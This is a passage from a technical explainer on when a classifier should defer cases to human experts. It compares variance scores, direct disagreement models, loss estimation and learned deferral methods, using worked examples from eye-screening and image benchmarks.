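and the bias is the average of this excess over all photographs. In the example it is 0.25 - 0.09 = 0.16. The algebra is the same as for the ensemble split, with patients' histories in place of networks.

Raghu and colleagues also give an extreme example. Each case is a number drawn from one of two equally common bell curves, centred on -1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the label is the curve it came from. Doctors see the number, but the model receives only its absolute value.

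| Doctors see | Model sees | Doctors' probability for the curve at 1 | True variance | Score from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or -0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 or 0.45 | 0.248 | 0.25 |
| 1 or -1 | 1 | 0.88 or 0.12 | 0.105 | 0.25 |
| 2 or -2 | 2 | 0.98 or 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.25 |

Without the number's sign, both curves are always equally likely, so the classifier scores every case 0.5 and those scores can't rank the cases. A model that predicts variance directly can learn the true variance exactly, because a number and its negative have the same variance.

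The ranking is wrong here because the excess differs so much between cases, from 0.002 in the first row to 0.232 in the last. If the excess were the same for every case, the ranking would be correct. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a direct model will rank cases better.

### Results on eye photographs

Most photographs in the main dataset had one to three grades, and the doctors disagreed on more than 20% of the photographs about whether to refer the patient. The direct models could learn only from photographs with more than one grade, and there were too few of these to train a large image network well. The researchers therefore trained small networks on the internal features of a classifier that had been trained on all the photographs. Predicting the exact amount of disagreement worked poorly, so these networks predicted only whether it was high or low.

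The table shows the AUC for identifying each kind of photograph.

| Photographs to identify | Best score from a classifier | Best direct model |
|---|---|---|
| High variance among the grades | 0.706 | 0.748 |
| High chance that two grades differ | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| Majority grade differs from the consensus | 0.790 | 0.810 |
| Typical doctor and consensus differ on referral | 0.855 | 0.862 |

The last two rows come from a smaller, cleaner set of photographs. Each photograph typically had more than ten grades from specialists, plus a consensus grade that three doctors reached by discussion. Every direct model beat every classifier-based score on this set, but the best direct model led by less than one percentage point on referral, the decision that matters most to a clinic. These results are from 2019 and used an image network of that time, so the margins could be different now.

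It is also unclear how much of the gain came from removing the bias. In another test, Raghu and colleagues blurred ordinary images and made the labels less reliable as the blur increased. Nothing was hidden from the model, but direct prediction still raised the AUC from 0.758 to 0.880 on house numbers and from 0.791 to 0.853 on CIFAR-10.

On the eye photographs, a direct model's AUC for disagreement fell from 0.781 to 0.759 when it received only the classifier's final raw outputs, without the classifier's internal features. That was slightly below the best classifier-based score.

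### When the bias is a reason to defer

A clinic that wants to reduce mistakes may do better with the "biased" score. Suppose two kinds of photograph both have m(x) = 0.5. The patient's history doesn't change the probability of needing a referral for the first kind, but for the second it moves that probability to 0.95 or 0.05, equally often.

| | History irrelevant | History decisive |
|---|---|---|
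| Variance score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average disagreement, p(1 - p) | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Excess | 0 | 0.2025 |
| Classifier's mistakes per 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Mistakes per 100 by an ideal doctor with the history | 50 | 5 |

Ranking by disagreement sends photographs of the first kind to a doctor before those of the second, even though reviewing 100 of the first kind prevents no mistakes and reviewing 100 of the second prevents 45.

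The excess is the part of the uncertainty that the doctor's extra information resolves, so a large excess can be a reason to defer. Raghu and colleagues did not test this inference from the formula. It holds only if p is the chance that the patient needs a referral, not the chance that a doctor would recommend one, and if the reviewing doctor has the history.

In principle, a clinic could estimate the excess by subtracting a direct model's prediction of p(1 - p) from the variance score. But any error in m(x) would end up in the difference, so an overconfident classifier could make a useful review look worthless.

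Choosing patients for a second opinion is a different problem because one doctor has already judged the case. High expected disagreement suggests that another doctor might reach a different answer, and the tests against consensus grades support using it to choose these patients.

### The classifier's own loss

Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, compare two ways to estimate the loss that a classifier will incur on a given case:

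- The plug-in method multiplies the loss for each possible label by that label's estimated probability and adds up the results.
- The regression method records the classifier's actual losses on labelled cases and trains a model to predict them from the input.

If a mistake has a loss of 1 and the classifier answers "refer", the plug-in estimate of the expected loss is 1 minus the estimated probability of "refer". With an estimated probability of 0.75 and a true probability of 0.7, the estimated loss is 0.25 instead of 0.3. More generally, the expected loss is a weighted sum of the label probabilities, so the plug-in error can't exceed the largest possible loss multiplied by the total gap between the estimated and true probabilities. This inequality is the core of the theorem, and it means that better probability estimates give a tighter limit on the error.

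Regression has a weaker guarantee. With more data, it approaches the best model of its type, but that model may not be able to represent the classifier's pattern of mistakes. Vasilyev and colleagues prove that when the input fully determines the label, the upper bound on the plug-in error shrinks towards zero as the data grows. For some classifiers, the regression error does not shrink towards zero.

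The plug-in method's advantage comes partly from the comparison's assumption that the probability model can represent the true probabilities, with no matching assumption about the regression model. The counterexample uses a classifier whose answers form an infinitely intricate pattern that no continuous model can reproduce from the input. The plug-in formula uses the classifier's answer, which the regression model does not receive, though in practice engineers can supply it as an extra input.

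The experiments used CIFAR-10 images. The classifier in this table was a small network with an average log loss of 1.30, and the errors are the differences between estimated and actual losses.

| Estimate | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, small network's probabilities | 0.96 | 4.06 |
| Plug-in, stronger network's probabilities | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Plug-in, stronger network, recalibrated | 1.71 | 5.13 |
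| Regression on a trained classifier's features | 1.09 | 4.07 |
| Regression from scratch, small network | 2.36 | 10.86 |
| Regression from scratch, stronger network | 2.77 | 15.10 |

Much of the best plug-in estimate's lead comes from the stronger network, which was pretrained on the much larger ImageNet dataset. A clinic with such a network would normally use it as the classifier. When both methods used the small network's design, the error was 0.96 for the plug-in estimate and 1.09 for regression, and the squared errors were nearly equal.

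The two models trained from scratch are weak evidence against regression in general, because both had a higher average absolute error than they would have had by estimating zero loss for every image. Log loss is never negative, so the error from always estimating zero equals the average loss, 1.30.

For a more accurate classifier, with an average loss of 0.57, the three regression models had squared errors of 1.83 to 1.89. One of the plug-in estimates was slightly worse, at 1.92, but the best had a squared error of 1.40.

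### When recalibration made the estimates worse

Recalibrating the stronger network's probabilities with Platt scaling raised the average absolute error from 0.28 to 1.71. With the more accurate classifier, it raised the squared error from 1.40 to 5.46. Vasilyev and colleagues suggest that Platt scaling corrects probabilities on average over a group but can distort them for individual cases.

That may be part of the explanation, but an error of 1.71 is again worse than estimating zero every time, which suggests that the correction itself fitted badly. Log loss can greatly magnify such a problem. Suppose a classifier gives "refer" a probability of 0.999, so its loss is 6.9 if the patient doesn't need a referral. If recalibration raises the estimated chance that the patient doesn't need one from 0.01 to 0.2, the estimated loss rises from 0.07 to 1.38. When the loss counts mistakes, the same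 change raises the estimate only from 0.01 to 0.2.

The result is a good reason to check recalibrated probabilities on new cases before using them to set prices or cutoffs, but it doesn't show that calibration generally makes loss estimates worse.

### Does a better estimate give better deferral?

Vasilyev and colleagues then deferred each image whose estimated loss exceeded the penalty for consulting an expert. The table shows the average loss per image, counting the classifier's log loss on the images it kept and the penalty for each one it deferred. The classifier was a small ResNet, a common type of neural network for images.

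| Source of the estimate | Average absolute error | Cost at a price of 0.2 | Cost at a price of 1 | Cost at a price of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, small network | 1.48 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Plug-in, ResNet | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Plug-in, stronger network | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Regression on features | 1.03 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Plug-in estimates from the stronger network gave lower costs than regression at every expert price. But the ResNet estimates, which had the smallest average error, gave higher costs than both other plug-in estimates when that price was 0.2. As with Chow's rule, an error in the estimate matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the price.

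At a price of 0.2, deferring every image would cost 0.20. The ResNet plug-in and the regression model both cost more than that, so sending every image to the expert would have been better than using their estimates.

Regression on observed losses did better on tasks where the prediction is a number, such as a building's energy efficiency. These tasks have no class probabilities, so the plug-in formula for classifiers can't be used. In tests on eight datasets with four deferral penalties each, a neural network paired with a random forest that predicted the network's squared error matched or beat a leading earlier method in 30 of 32 comparisons. Some of those results were easy to match, though. On three datasets, the average loss, including penalties, equalled the deferral penalty at all four settings, which suggests that the system deferred nearly everything.

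### Different targets, different data

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because hidden information affects their targets differently. In the example with two histories, a referral is wrong for half of the patients with that photograph, so the classifier's predicted error of 0.5 is correct. Expected loss is a weighted sum of probabilities, so averaging the probabilities over the histories before computing it doesn't change the result. But disagreement is a concave function of the probability, so averaging first overstates it.

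The data differed too. Raghu and colleagues had several doctors' grades for many photographs, so they could observe disagreement. CIFAR-10 has only one label per image, which is enough to calculate a classifier's loss but not to determine whether people would disagree.

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, explain when a trained error model can beat the classifier's own estimate. For squared loss, that estimate is exactly the variance score. If y is the actual label, 0 or 1, and m is the classifier's probability, then

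(y - m)² - m(1 - m) = (y - m)(1 - 2m).

An error model improves on the variance score only by predicting the right-hand side. To do that, it must find cases where the labels differ from m in a consistent direction, meaning cases where the classifier is miscalibrated.

Of the 300 photographs with m(x) = 0.8 in the earlier example, 90% of those from the old camera and 60% of those from the new one need a referral. An error model that knows the camera can predict an average squared loss of 0.10 for the old camera and 0.28 for the new one, instead of 0.16 for both. But correcting the probabilities separately for each camera, as described earlier, would improve the forecasts as well as the queue.

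They prove that if an error model lowers the squared error of the loss estimates by some amount, the classifier must have a calibration error of at least half that amount on some weighting of cases. Conversely, if the classifier has a calibration error of size v, a slightly more flexible error model can lower the squared error by at least v².

At m = 0.5, squared loss is 0.25 whichever label is correct. If a classifier gave 0.5 to photographs that all need a referral, an error model trained on squared loss would not reveal the mistake. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several loss functions that have this problem at different values of m.

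In the paper's tests on bank marketing and credit default data, error models clearly improved on poorly calibrated classifiers such as naive Bayes, but barely improved on logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, even within subgroups. According to the paper, error models should be more useful when they have information that the classifier lacked. For example, a hospital that uses an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere could give the error model its own patients' histories.

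Results on image networks are similar. Rabanser and Papernot trained small error models on the networks' internal features. The error models added little to the networks' own confidence scores on CIFAR-10. They added more on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 196 types of car, but little when the classifier was an ensemble of five networks. These gains were in squared error, which can fall when the estimates change in size but not in order, so they don't prove that the queue improved.

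*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, including models trained to predict the classifier's loss or whether its answer was correct. Most methods' AUC for detecting errors was within 0.014 of the plain classifier's. Two methods that learn a distribution over class probabilities did considerably better, but their classifiers were less accurate, so they had no advantage in accuracy on the accepted images.

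Almost all the methods had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with how much people disagreed about an image. Many images are tied, so the highest achievable correlation is below 1, but its exact value is unknown. Still, a score that is good at finding a classifier's errors may be a poor guide to human disagreement.

### Too few mistakes to learn from

An error model learns from the classifier's mistakes, and a good classifier makes few. If it is wrong on 4% of photographs, 1,000 labelled photographs give the error model only about 40 mistakes to learn from. The photographs must also be outside the classifier's training data, because a network can fit that data so closely that it makes almost no mistakes on it.

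Holding back those photographs leaves fewer for training the classifier. Vasilyev and colleagues used 50% of their images for the classifiers, 40% for the loss models and 10% for testing. Rabanser and Papernot held back 20% of their training images for the error models.

Small differences in error rates are especially hard to learn. A clinic needs about 1,200 labelled photographs from each group to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% rate, and even then the expected difference is only twice its standard error.

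The classifier's probabilities have the same kind of noise, but the classifier usually learns from more labels, and its task is often simpler. For example, bleeding in the retina makes disease more likely on any photograph. An error model has to learn that bleeding makes a mistake more likely if the classifier cleared the patient and less likely if it referred the patient. The plug-in formula accounts for this automatically because it uses the classifier's answer.

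The trained error model for the Columbia River cost more than a simple confidence rule, and the trained networks in eye screening lost their advantage at finding an error-free group on the second dataset. One reason for both results may be that the models had few mistakes to learn from.

Disagreements are more common than mistakes, so they are easier to collect, but a few grades per photograph measure disagreement poorly. If each doctor independently refers a patient with probability 0.9, two doctors agree 82% of the time, so most photographs of such patients would enter the training data as cases without disagreement. More grades per photograph reduce this noise but take more of the doctors' time.

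A clinic with few recorded mistakes can use m(x) as an input to the error model and train the model to predict only a correction to the classifier's estimate. Heavy penalties on large corrections keep the model close to that estimate unless the data consistently support a different one. As with an ensemble, the clinic should keep the error model only if reviewers find more mistakes in fresh cases with the new queue than with the old one.

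## What changes when the human's own errors are counted?

The variance score measures only the classifier's doubt, and photographs that are hard for a classifier may be just as hard for doctors.

Suppose a clinic has 100 photographs of each kind in this table, and enough doctors to review 100 in total.

| | Badly blurred | Sharp, with a subtle sign of disease |
|---|---|---|
| m(x) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Variance score | 0.25 | 0.16 |
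| Classifier's error | 50% | 20% |
| Doctor's error | 50% | 2% |
| Mistakes prevented by 100 reviews | 0 | 18 |

Deferring the cases with the highest predicted variance sends all the blurred photographs to doctors, and the clinic still makes 70 mistakes, the same number as with no reviews. If doctors reviewed the sharp photographs instead, the clinic would make 52.

Human review can also do harm. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of melanomas without pigment. If a model often misjudges them but doctors misjudge them even more often, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

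### Allocating the doctors' time

Raghu and colleagues treat the choice as an allocation problem. Let g(x) be the classifier's expected loss on photograph x, and f(x, k) the expected loss when k doctors read it. The clinic has B readings in total. It chooses which photographs to automate, and how many readings each of the others gets, to minimize

sum of g(x) over automated photographs + sum of f(x, k) over the rest.

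When the clinic divides the readings equally, as in the tests, it ranks the photographs for a given automated share by human error minus model error, f(x, k) - g(x). It then automates those with the highest values.

The ranking can depend on what share of the photographs is automated. If the clinic automates two thirds of them, doctors can read each remaining photograph three times instead of once. The table shows the error of a majority vote when three doctors judge a photograph independently.

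| One doctor's error | Majority of three |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.104 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 |

Extra readings help most on moderately hard photographs, and they make things worse when most doctors are wrong. Suppose the classifier's error rate is 0.30 on one photograph and 0.13 on another, while a single doctor's is 0.20 on the first and 0.02 on the second. One doctor's reading reduces error slightly more on the second photograph (by 0.11, against 0.10 on the first), but a majority vote of three independent readings reduces it more on the first (by 0.196, against 0.129 on the second).

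Raghu and colleagues estimated doctors' errors with a network trained to predict whether doctors would disagree. Disagreement is an imperfect substitute for error, because a photograph that every doctor misreads in the same way counts as easy.

### Why the difference gives the best ranking

*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves that for any fixed classifier and review budget, the best policy defers a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by more than a cutoff that is the same for every case.

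The proof starts from the total loss when the clinic automates everything. Deferring a case replaces the model's loss g with the human's loss h, so

total loss = sum of g over all cases - sum of (g - h) over deferred cases.

The first sum doesn't depend on which cases the clinic defers, so the total is lowest when the clinic defers the cases with the largest positive gains, g - h. If a deferred case had a smaller gain than an automated one, swapping the two would lower the total without using another review.

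When the budget is too small to cover every case with a positive gain, the cutoff is the gain from the last review, which is roughly what one more review would be worth. Otherwise, the cutoff is zero and some reviews go unused. Ranking cases by variance gives no such stopping point, and a clinic that always fills its quota may send doctors cases on which they do worse than the classifier.

The human loss in this rule has to be the average loss of individual reviewers, not the loss of their average answer. Suppose a patient needs a referral and 70% of doctors say so. The average answer is 0.7, with a squared loss of 0.09, but a randomly chosen doctor has an expected squared loss of 0.3. The difference of 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3, the variance of the doctors' answers. A clinic that measures its doctors' loss by their consensus grade will overstate how much a single doctor helps.

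### Learning when to defer

The rule needs two expected losses that nobody knows for a new case. Learned deferral estimates the comparison from past cases. In Madras and colleagues' version, a network produces both m(x) and a probability of deferral, π. Training has three steps:

1. For each past case, the system calculates the loss of the model's answer and the loss of the human's recorded answer, using the true label.
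2. It combines them as (1 - π) × model loss + π × human loss, plus a charge for deferring if reviews are expensive.
3. It adjusts the network to lower the total, which raises π on the kinds of cases where the human did better.

After training, the system defers a new case when π is above 0.5.

Madras and colleagues tested this on predictions of reoffending and of patients' other illnesses. In place of a human reviewer, they used another network with additional information and reversed 30% of its decisions for one group (younger defendants in one dataset, men in the other). The learned system deferred less often for the group where this reviewer was unreliable. Two thresholds on m(x) couldn't make this adjustment, because m(x) doesn't identify the group. The learned system's best results beat both the model and the reviewer, although the reviewer was less accurate overall than the model.

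The simulated reviewer had an unrealistic advantage on the reoffending data because its extra information was whether the defendant later reoffended violently, which no judge could know in advance.

### Deferral as an extra label

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "defer" as one more label. For a yes-or-no task, the network has three outputs that add up to 1: positive, negative and defer. The training loss for each case is

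-log(output for the true label) - log(output for "defer"),

with the second term included only if the human was right. When the human was wrong, training rewards only the correct label. When the human was right, it rewards both the correct label and "defer".

Let r be the chance that the human is right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs that minimize this loss are m/(1 + r) for positive, (1 - m)/(1 + r) for negative and r/(1 + r) for defer. "Defer" is therefore the largest output exactly when the human is more likely to be right than the classifier. For the photographs at the start of this section, the ideal outputs are:

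| Photograph | Positive | Negative | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly blurred | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Sharp, subtle sign | 0.404 | 0.101 | 0.495 |

A clinic with a fixed number of reviews should rank cases by the gain, not by the raw gap between "defer" and the larger of the other two outputs. The gap equals the gain divided by 1 + r, so it shrinks the gain most where the human is most reliable. Dividing the gap by 1 minus the "defer" output recovers the gain. For example, a case with r = 1 and a classifier accuracy of 0.7 has a gain of 0.30 and a gap of 0.150. A case with r = 0.78 and a classifier accuracy of 0.5 has a smaller gain, 0.28, but a larger gap, 0.157. Okati and colleagues ranked cases by the raw gap when they used this method as a baseline, which may have put the method at a disadvantage.

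### What joint training adds

Raghu and colleagues trained the classifier first and then estimated its errors and the human's. Mozannar and Sontag object that a classifier trained this way can't adapt to the human. A small model may do better if training sacrifices accuracy on cases that people handle well to improve it on the others.

Okati and colleagues illustrate this with 72 artificial data points and a model too simple to fit them all.

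| Classifier trained for | Deferral policy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | None | 0.0053 |
| All cases | Best for that classifier | 0.0020 |
| The cases it keeps | Best for that classifier | 0.0009 |
| The cases it keeps | Best for the classifier in the first two rows | 0.0031 |

Training the classifier for the cases it keeps more than halved the loss, but the last row shows that a specialized classifier does badly if it has to decide cases it was trained to leave to people. This could happen at a clinic that loses half its doctors.

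On real data, joint training seems to help most when data is scarce. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who is always right on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and guesses on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the joint system was right on 70.1% of images, compared with 62.3% for a system that estimated model and human error separately. The two approaches were nearly tied, at 92.9% and 92.4%, on tweets that might contain hate speech, where the simulated reviewer was less accurate on African-American English.

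They also used the human labels in CIFAR-10H, drawing one at random for each image to represent a typical person. They trained on half of the dataset's 10,000 images, along with 50,000 others that had no human answers. For the best system, they first trained a model to predict when people would be wrong, then used its predictions for the images without human answers.

| System | Overall accuracy | Share automated | Accuracy on automated images |
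|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, human errors filled in | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Joint training, deferral learned afterwards | 96.0% | 60.8% | 98.1% |
| Separate error estimates | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

The typical person was right on 95.2% of images. The system with separate estimates was therefore no more accurate than people alone, although it needed them for only a fifth of the images. The best system sent almost half of the images to people, so the comparison doesn't show which system would be more accurate if both sent people the same share of images.

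Okati and colleagues compared methods at the same maximum budgets, on tweets and on photographs of galaxies. One of the other methods ranked cases by the classifier's top probability, which gives the same order as the variance score for the two galaxy types. Their own method had the lowest error rate on both datasets when people could take up to 80% of tweets or 60% of galaxies, but most clinics and platforms can review far fewer cases. They also used the most common human answer as the "true" label, so people could not be counted as wrong on any tweet that all its raters labelled the same way.

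Counting human error doesn't guarantee fairer results. In Mozannar and Sontag's hate-speech test, the classifier's false-alarm rate was 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. For a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups, the gap was 0.03. But when a system that estimated the classifier's and the reviewer's errors separately divided the tweets between them, the gap was 0.449, larger than for either alone.

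### Keeping the existing classifier

A clinic may not want to retrain a classifier that already works. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a small additional network to decide which cases to defer.

Each labelled case gets one weight for the classifier and one for the expert. The weight is exp(-loss/0.5), so if a mistake has a loss of 1, a correct answer gets a weight of 1 and a wrong one about 0.14. The additional network learns to distinguish the dataset weighted for the classifier from the one weighted for the expert. A case that only the expert got right makes deferral more likely for similar cases, while a case that both got right, or both got wrong, favours neither. The clinic can then change its review budget by moving the cutoff, without retraining.

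On clean data, this method performed about as well as its rivals, including plain deferral by confidence. Differences appeared when Soen and colleagues corrupted the data or made the expert a specialist. On a skin-image dataset, they trained a specialist on only a fifth of the images outside its specialty. Deferral by confidence and one of the learned methods did very badly there. The new method usually ranked first or second in the harder settings. However, all the experts were neural networks, so the results are little evidence of how people's errors are distributed.

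*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a system that avoids training. It uses conformal prediction to list the plausible labels for an image. The system accepts the label if there is only one, and if there are several, it sends the image to the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart.

The table compares this with the most accurate learned method on each dataset, using a ResNet-18 classifier.

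| Images | Method | Accuracy | Share deferred | Answers needed per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Conformal | 99.2% | 49% | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | Learned | 99.6% | 100% | 50,000 |
| Skin lesions | Conformal | 89.6% | 39% | 840 |
| Skin lesions | Learned | 89.2% | 15% | 8,000 |

On CIFAR-10, the learned method sent every image to a person, so it had learned only which person to ask. On skin lesions, it nearly matched the conformal method's accuracy with less than half as many human reviews. The skin-lesion experts were simulated, with accuracies from 14% to 80%.

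The conformal method is less useful to a clinic making a yes-or-no decision. Any doubtful list contains both labels, so "the best record on those labels" is the best overall record. With the simplest conformal score, the system again defers cases whose m(x) falls in a band centred on 0.5, and human error affects only the width of the band and the choice of doctor.

### The difficulty of measuring human error

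The main argument for a simple score is that estimating human error well takes a lot of expert time. Bary and colleagues found that the strongest learned method needed at least 11,400 answers from each expert to beat their own method reliably on CIFAR-10. At one minute per image, that is 190 hours of work per person, compared with 25 hours for the 1,500 answers their method used.

People also differ in accuracy. The 2,571 people who labelled the CIFAR-10 images were 94.9% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points. Each labelled 200 images, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points. If a case has a predicted error of 8%, review by someone who is wrong 5% of the time lowers the expected error, but review by someone who is wrong 10% of the time raises it.

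A system fitted to particular people may need retraining when the team changes. Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions from many people, because there is some evidence that people's decisions follow common patterns. A system trained this way depends less on any one person, but it can't learn that person's particular strengths.

Human error can also change once the system is in use. Suppose doctors were wrong on 5% of photographs in the training records but are wrong on 15% when they see only difficult ones all day. Sending them a photograph with a predicted error between 0.05 and 0.15 then makes a mistake more likely, even though it would appear to help based on the training records.

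The doctor's error rate also depends on what the system shows them. Suppose the doctor sees the classifier's answer on the sharp photographs with a subtle sign, and simply accepts it 30% of the time. The doctor's error rate rises from 2% to 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%, and 100 reviews prevent 12.6 mistakes instead of 18. Raghu and colleagues point out that it is hard to predict how people will combine their own judgement with an algorithm's, although their results were similar when they added the algorithm's answer to the doctors' votes.

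Limiting the labels an expert can choose from can also help. Bary and colleagues cite work by Straitouri and others in which experts who had to choose from a list of plausible labels did better than those who could override it. This can't help with a doubtful yes-or-no case, because the list contains both answers.

All these experiments use simulated reviewers or answers that people gave before any system chose their cases, so, like the mammography replay, they don't show how people perform on the cases a system defers to them. Okati and colleagues call for experiments that change how real work is divided. The Dutch radiologists made more mistakes on the exams where the AI was uncertain, but they were reading the full mix of exams.

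In tests on imbalanced data, Singh and colleagues found that deferral saved money as long as reviewers were wrong on less than 18% of cases. They assumed the reviewers' error rates instead of measuring them, so the 18% limit is specific to their costs and datasets.

Learned deferral also has practical problems. It did poorly at high deferral rates in the glaucoma comparison. In a clinic with few recorded decisions, it could easily estimate human error badly, while being more complicated than a simple score that ignores human error.

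### When the variance score still gives the right order

If the human's expected loss is the same on every case, subtracting it lowers all the gains from deferral by the same amount and does not change their order. Madras and colleagues likewise prove that, in training, learned deferral with a constant human loss is equivalent to ordinary rejection with an adjusted penalty. The variance score then remains optimal if the probabilities are true, the decision threshold is 0.5 and both kinds of mistake carry the same loss.

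Human error doesn't have to be constant, though. Let e be the classifier's predicted error (not the variance score, which is too small for this comparison) and h the human's error. A case with a higher e also has a higher gain, e - h, as long as h rises by less than e does. This follows from Okati and colleagues' rule. The table shows one pattern of human error that rises slowly enough, 0.05 + 0.4e, and one that doesn't, 2e².

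| Classifier's error | Human error, slow rise | Gain | Human error, fast rise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | -0.02 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

With the slow rise, the variance queue is in the right order, but the clinic should stop reviewing when the predicted error falls to about 0.083. With the fast rise, the best cases to review are in the middle of the queue, and those at the front gain nothing from review. The blurred and sharp photographs also break the condition, because the doctor's error differs by 48 percentage points between the two groups and the classifier's by only 30.

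The condition can fail even when doctors have one error rate for all patients with the disease and another for all patients without it. Suppose they miss 30% of diseased eyes and raise false alarms on 2% of healthy ones. Photographs with m(x) = 0.2 and m(x) = 0.8 have the same variance score, 0.16. At m(x) = 0.2, the doctors' expected error is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.076, so a review removes 0.124 expected mistakes. At m(x) = 0.8, their expected error is 0.244, so a review adds 0.044 expected mistakes.

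Unequal costs cause a similar problem. In the earlier example with a cost of 9 for a missed patient and 1 for a false alarm, a perfect reviewer saves 0.9 at m(x) = 0.1, 0.5 at m(x) = 0.5 and 0.45 at m(x) = 0.05. If the reviewer is wrong on 10% of both ill and healthy patients, the savings are 0.72, zero and 0.31. At 0.5, the expected cost of the patients the reviewer misses equals that of the false alarms the review prevents. The reviewer's expected loss therefore varies between cases even when the error rate is constant. Even expected cost, which was the right score for a perfect reviewer, wrongly ranks the case at 0.5 above the one at 0.05.

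A clinic can check for these problems without training a deferral system. It can take a few hundred past cases from each of several ranges of m(x) and compare the classifier's mistakes with those of doctors who judged the same cases independently. With 200 cases in a range and a doctor error rate of 20%, the standard error of that rate is about 2.8 percentage points. A sample of this size can reveal a large reversal like the one in the blurred photographs, but it can't rank cases whose gains differ by a point or two. The ranges below and above 0.5 need separate checks because the variance score is the same for m(x) and 1 − m(x), while doctors' error rates may differ.
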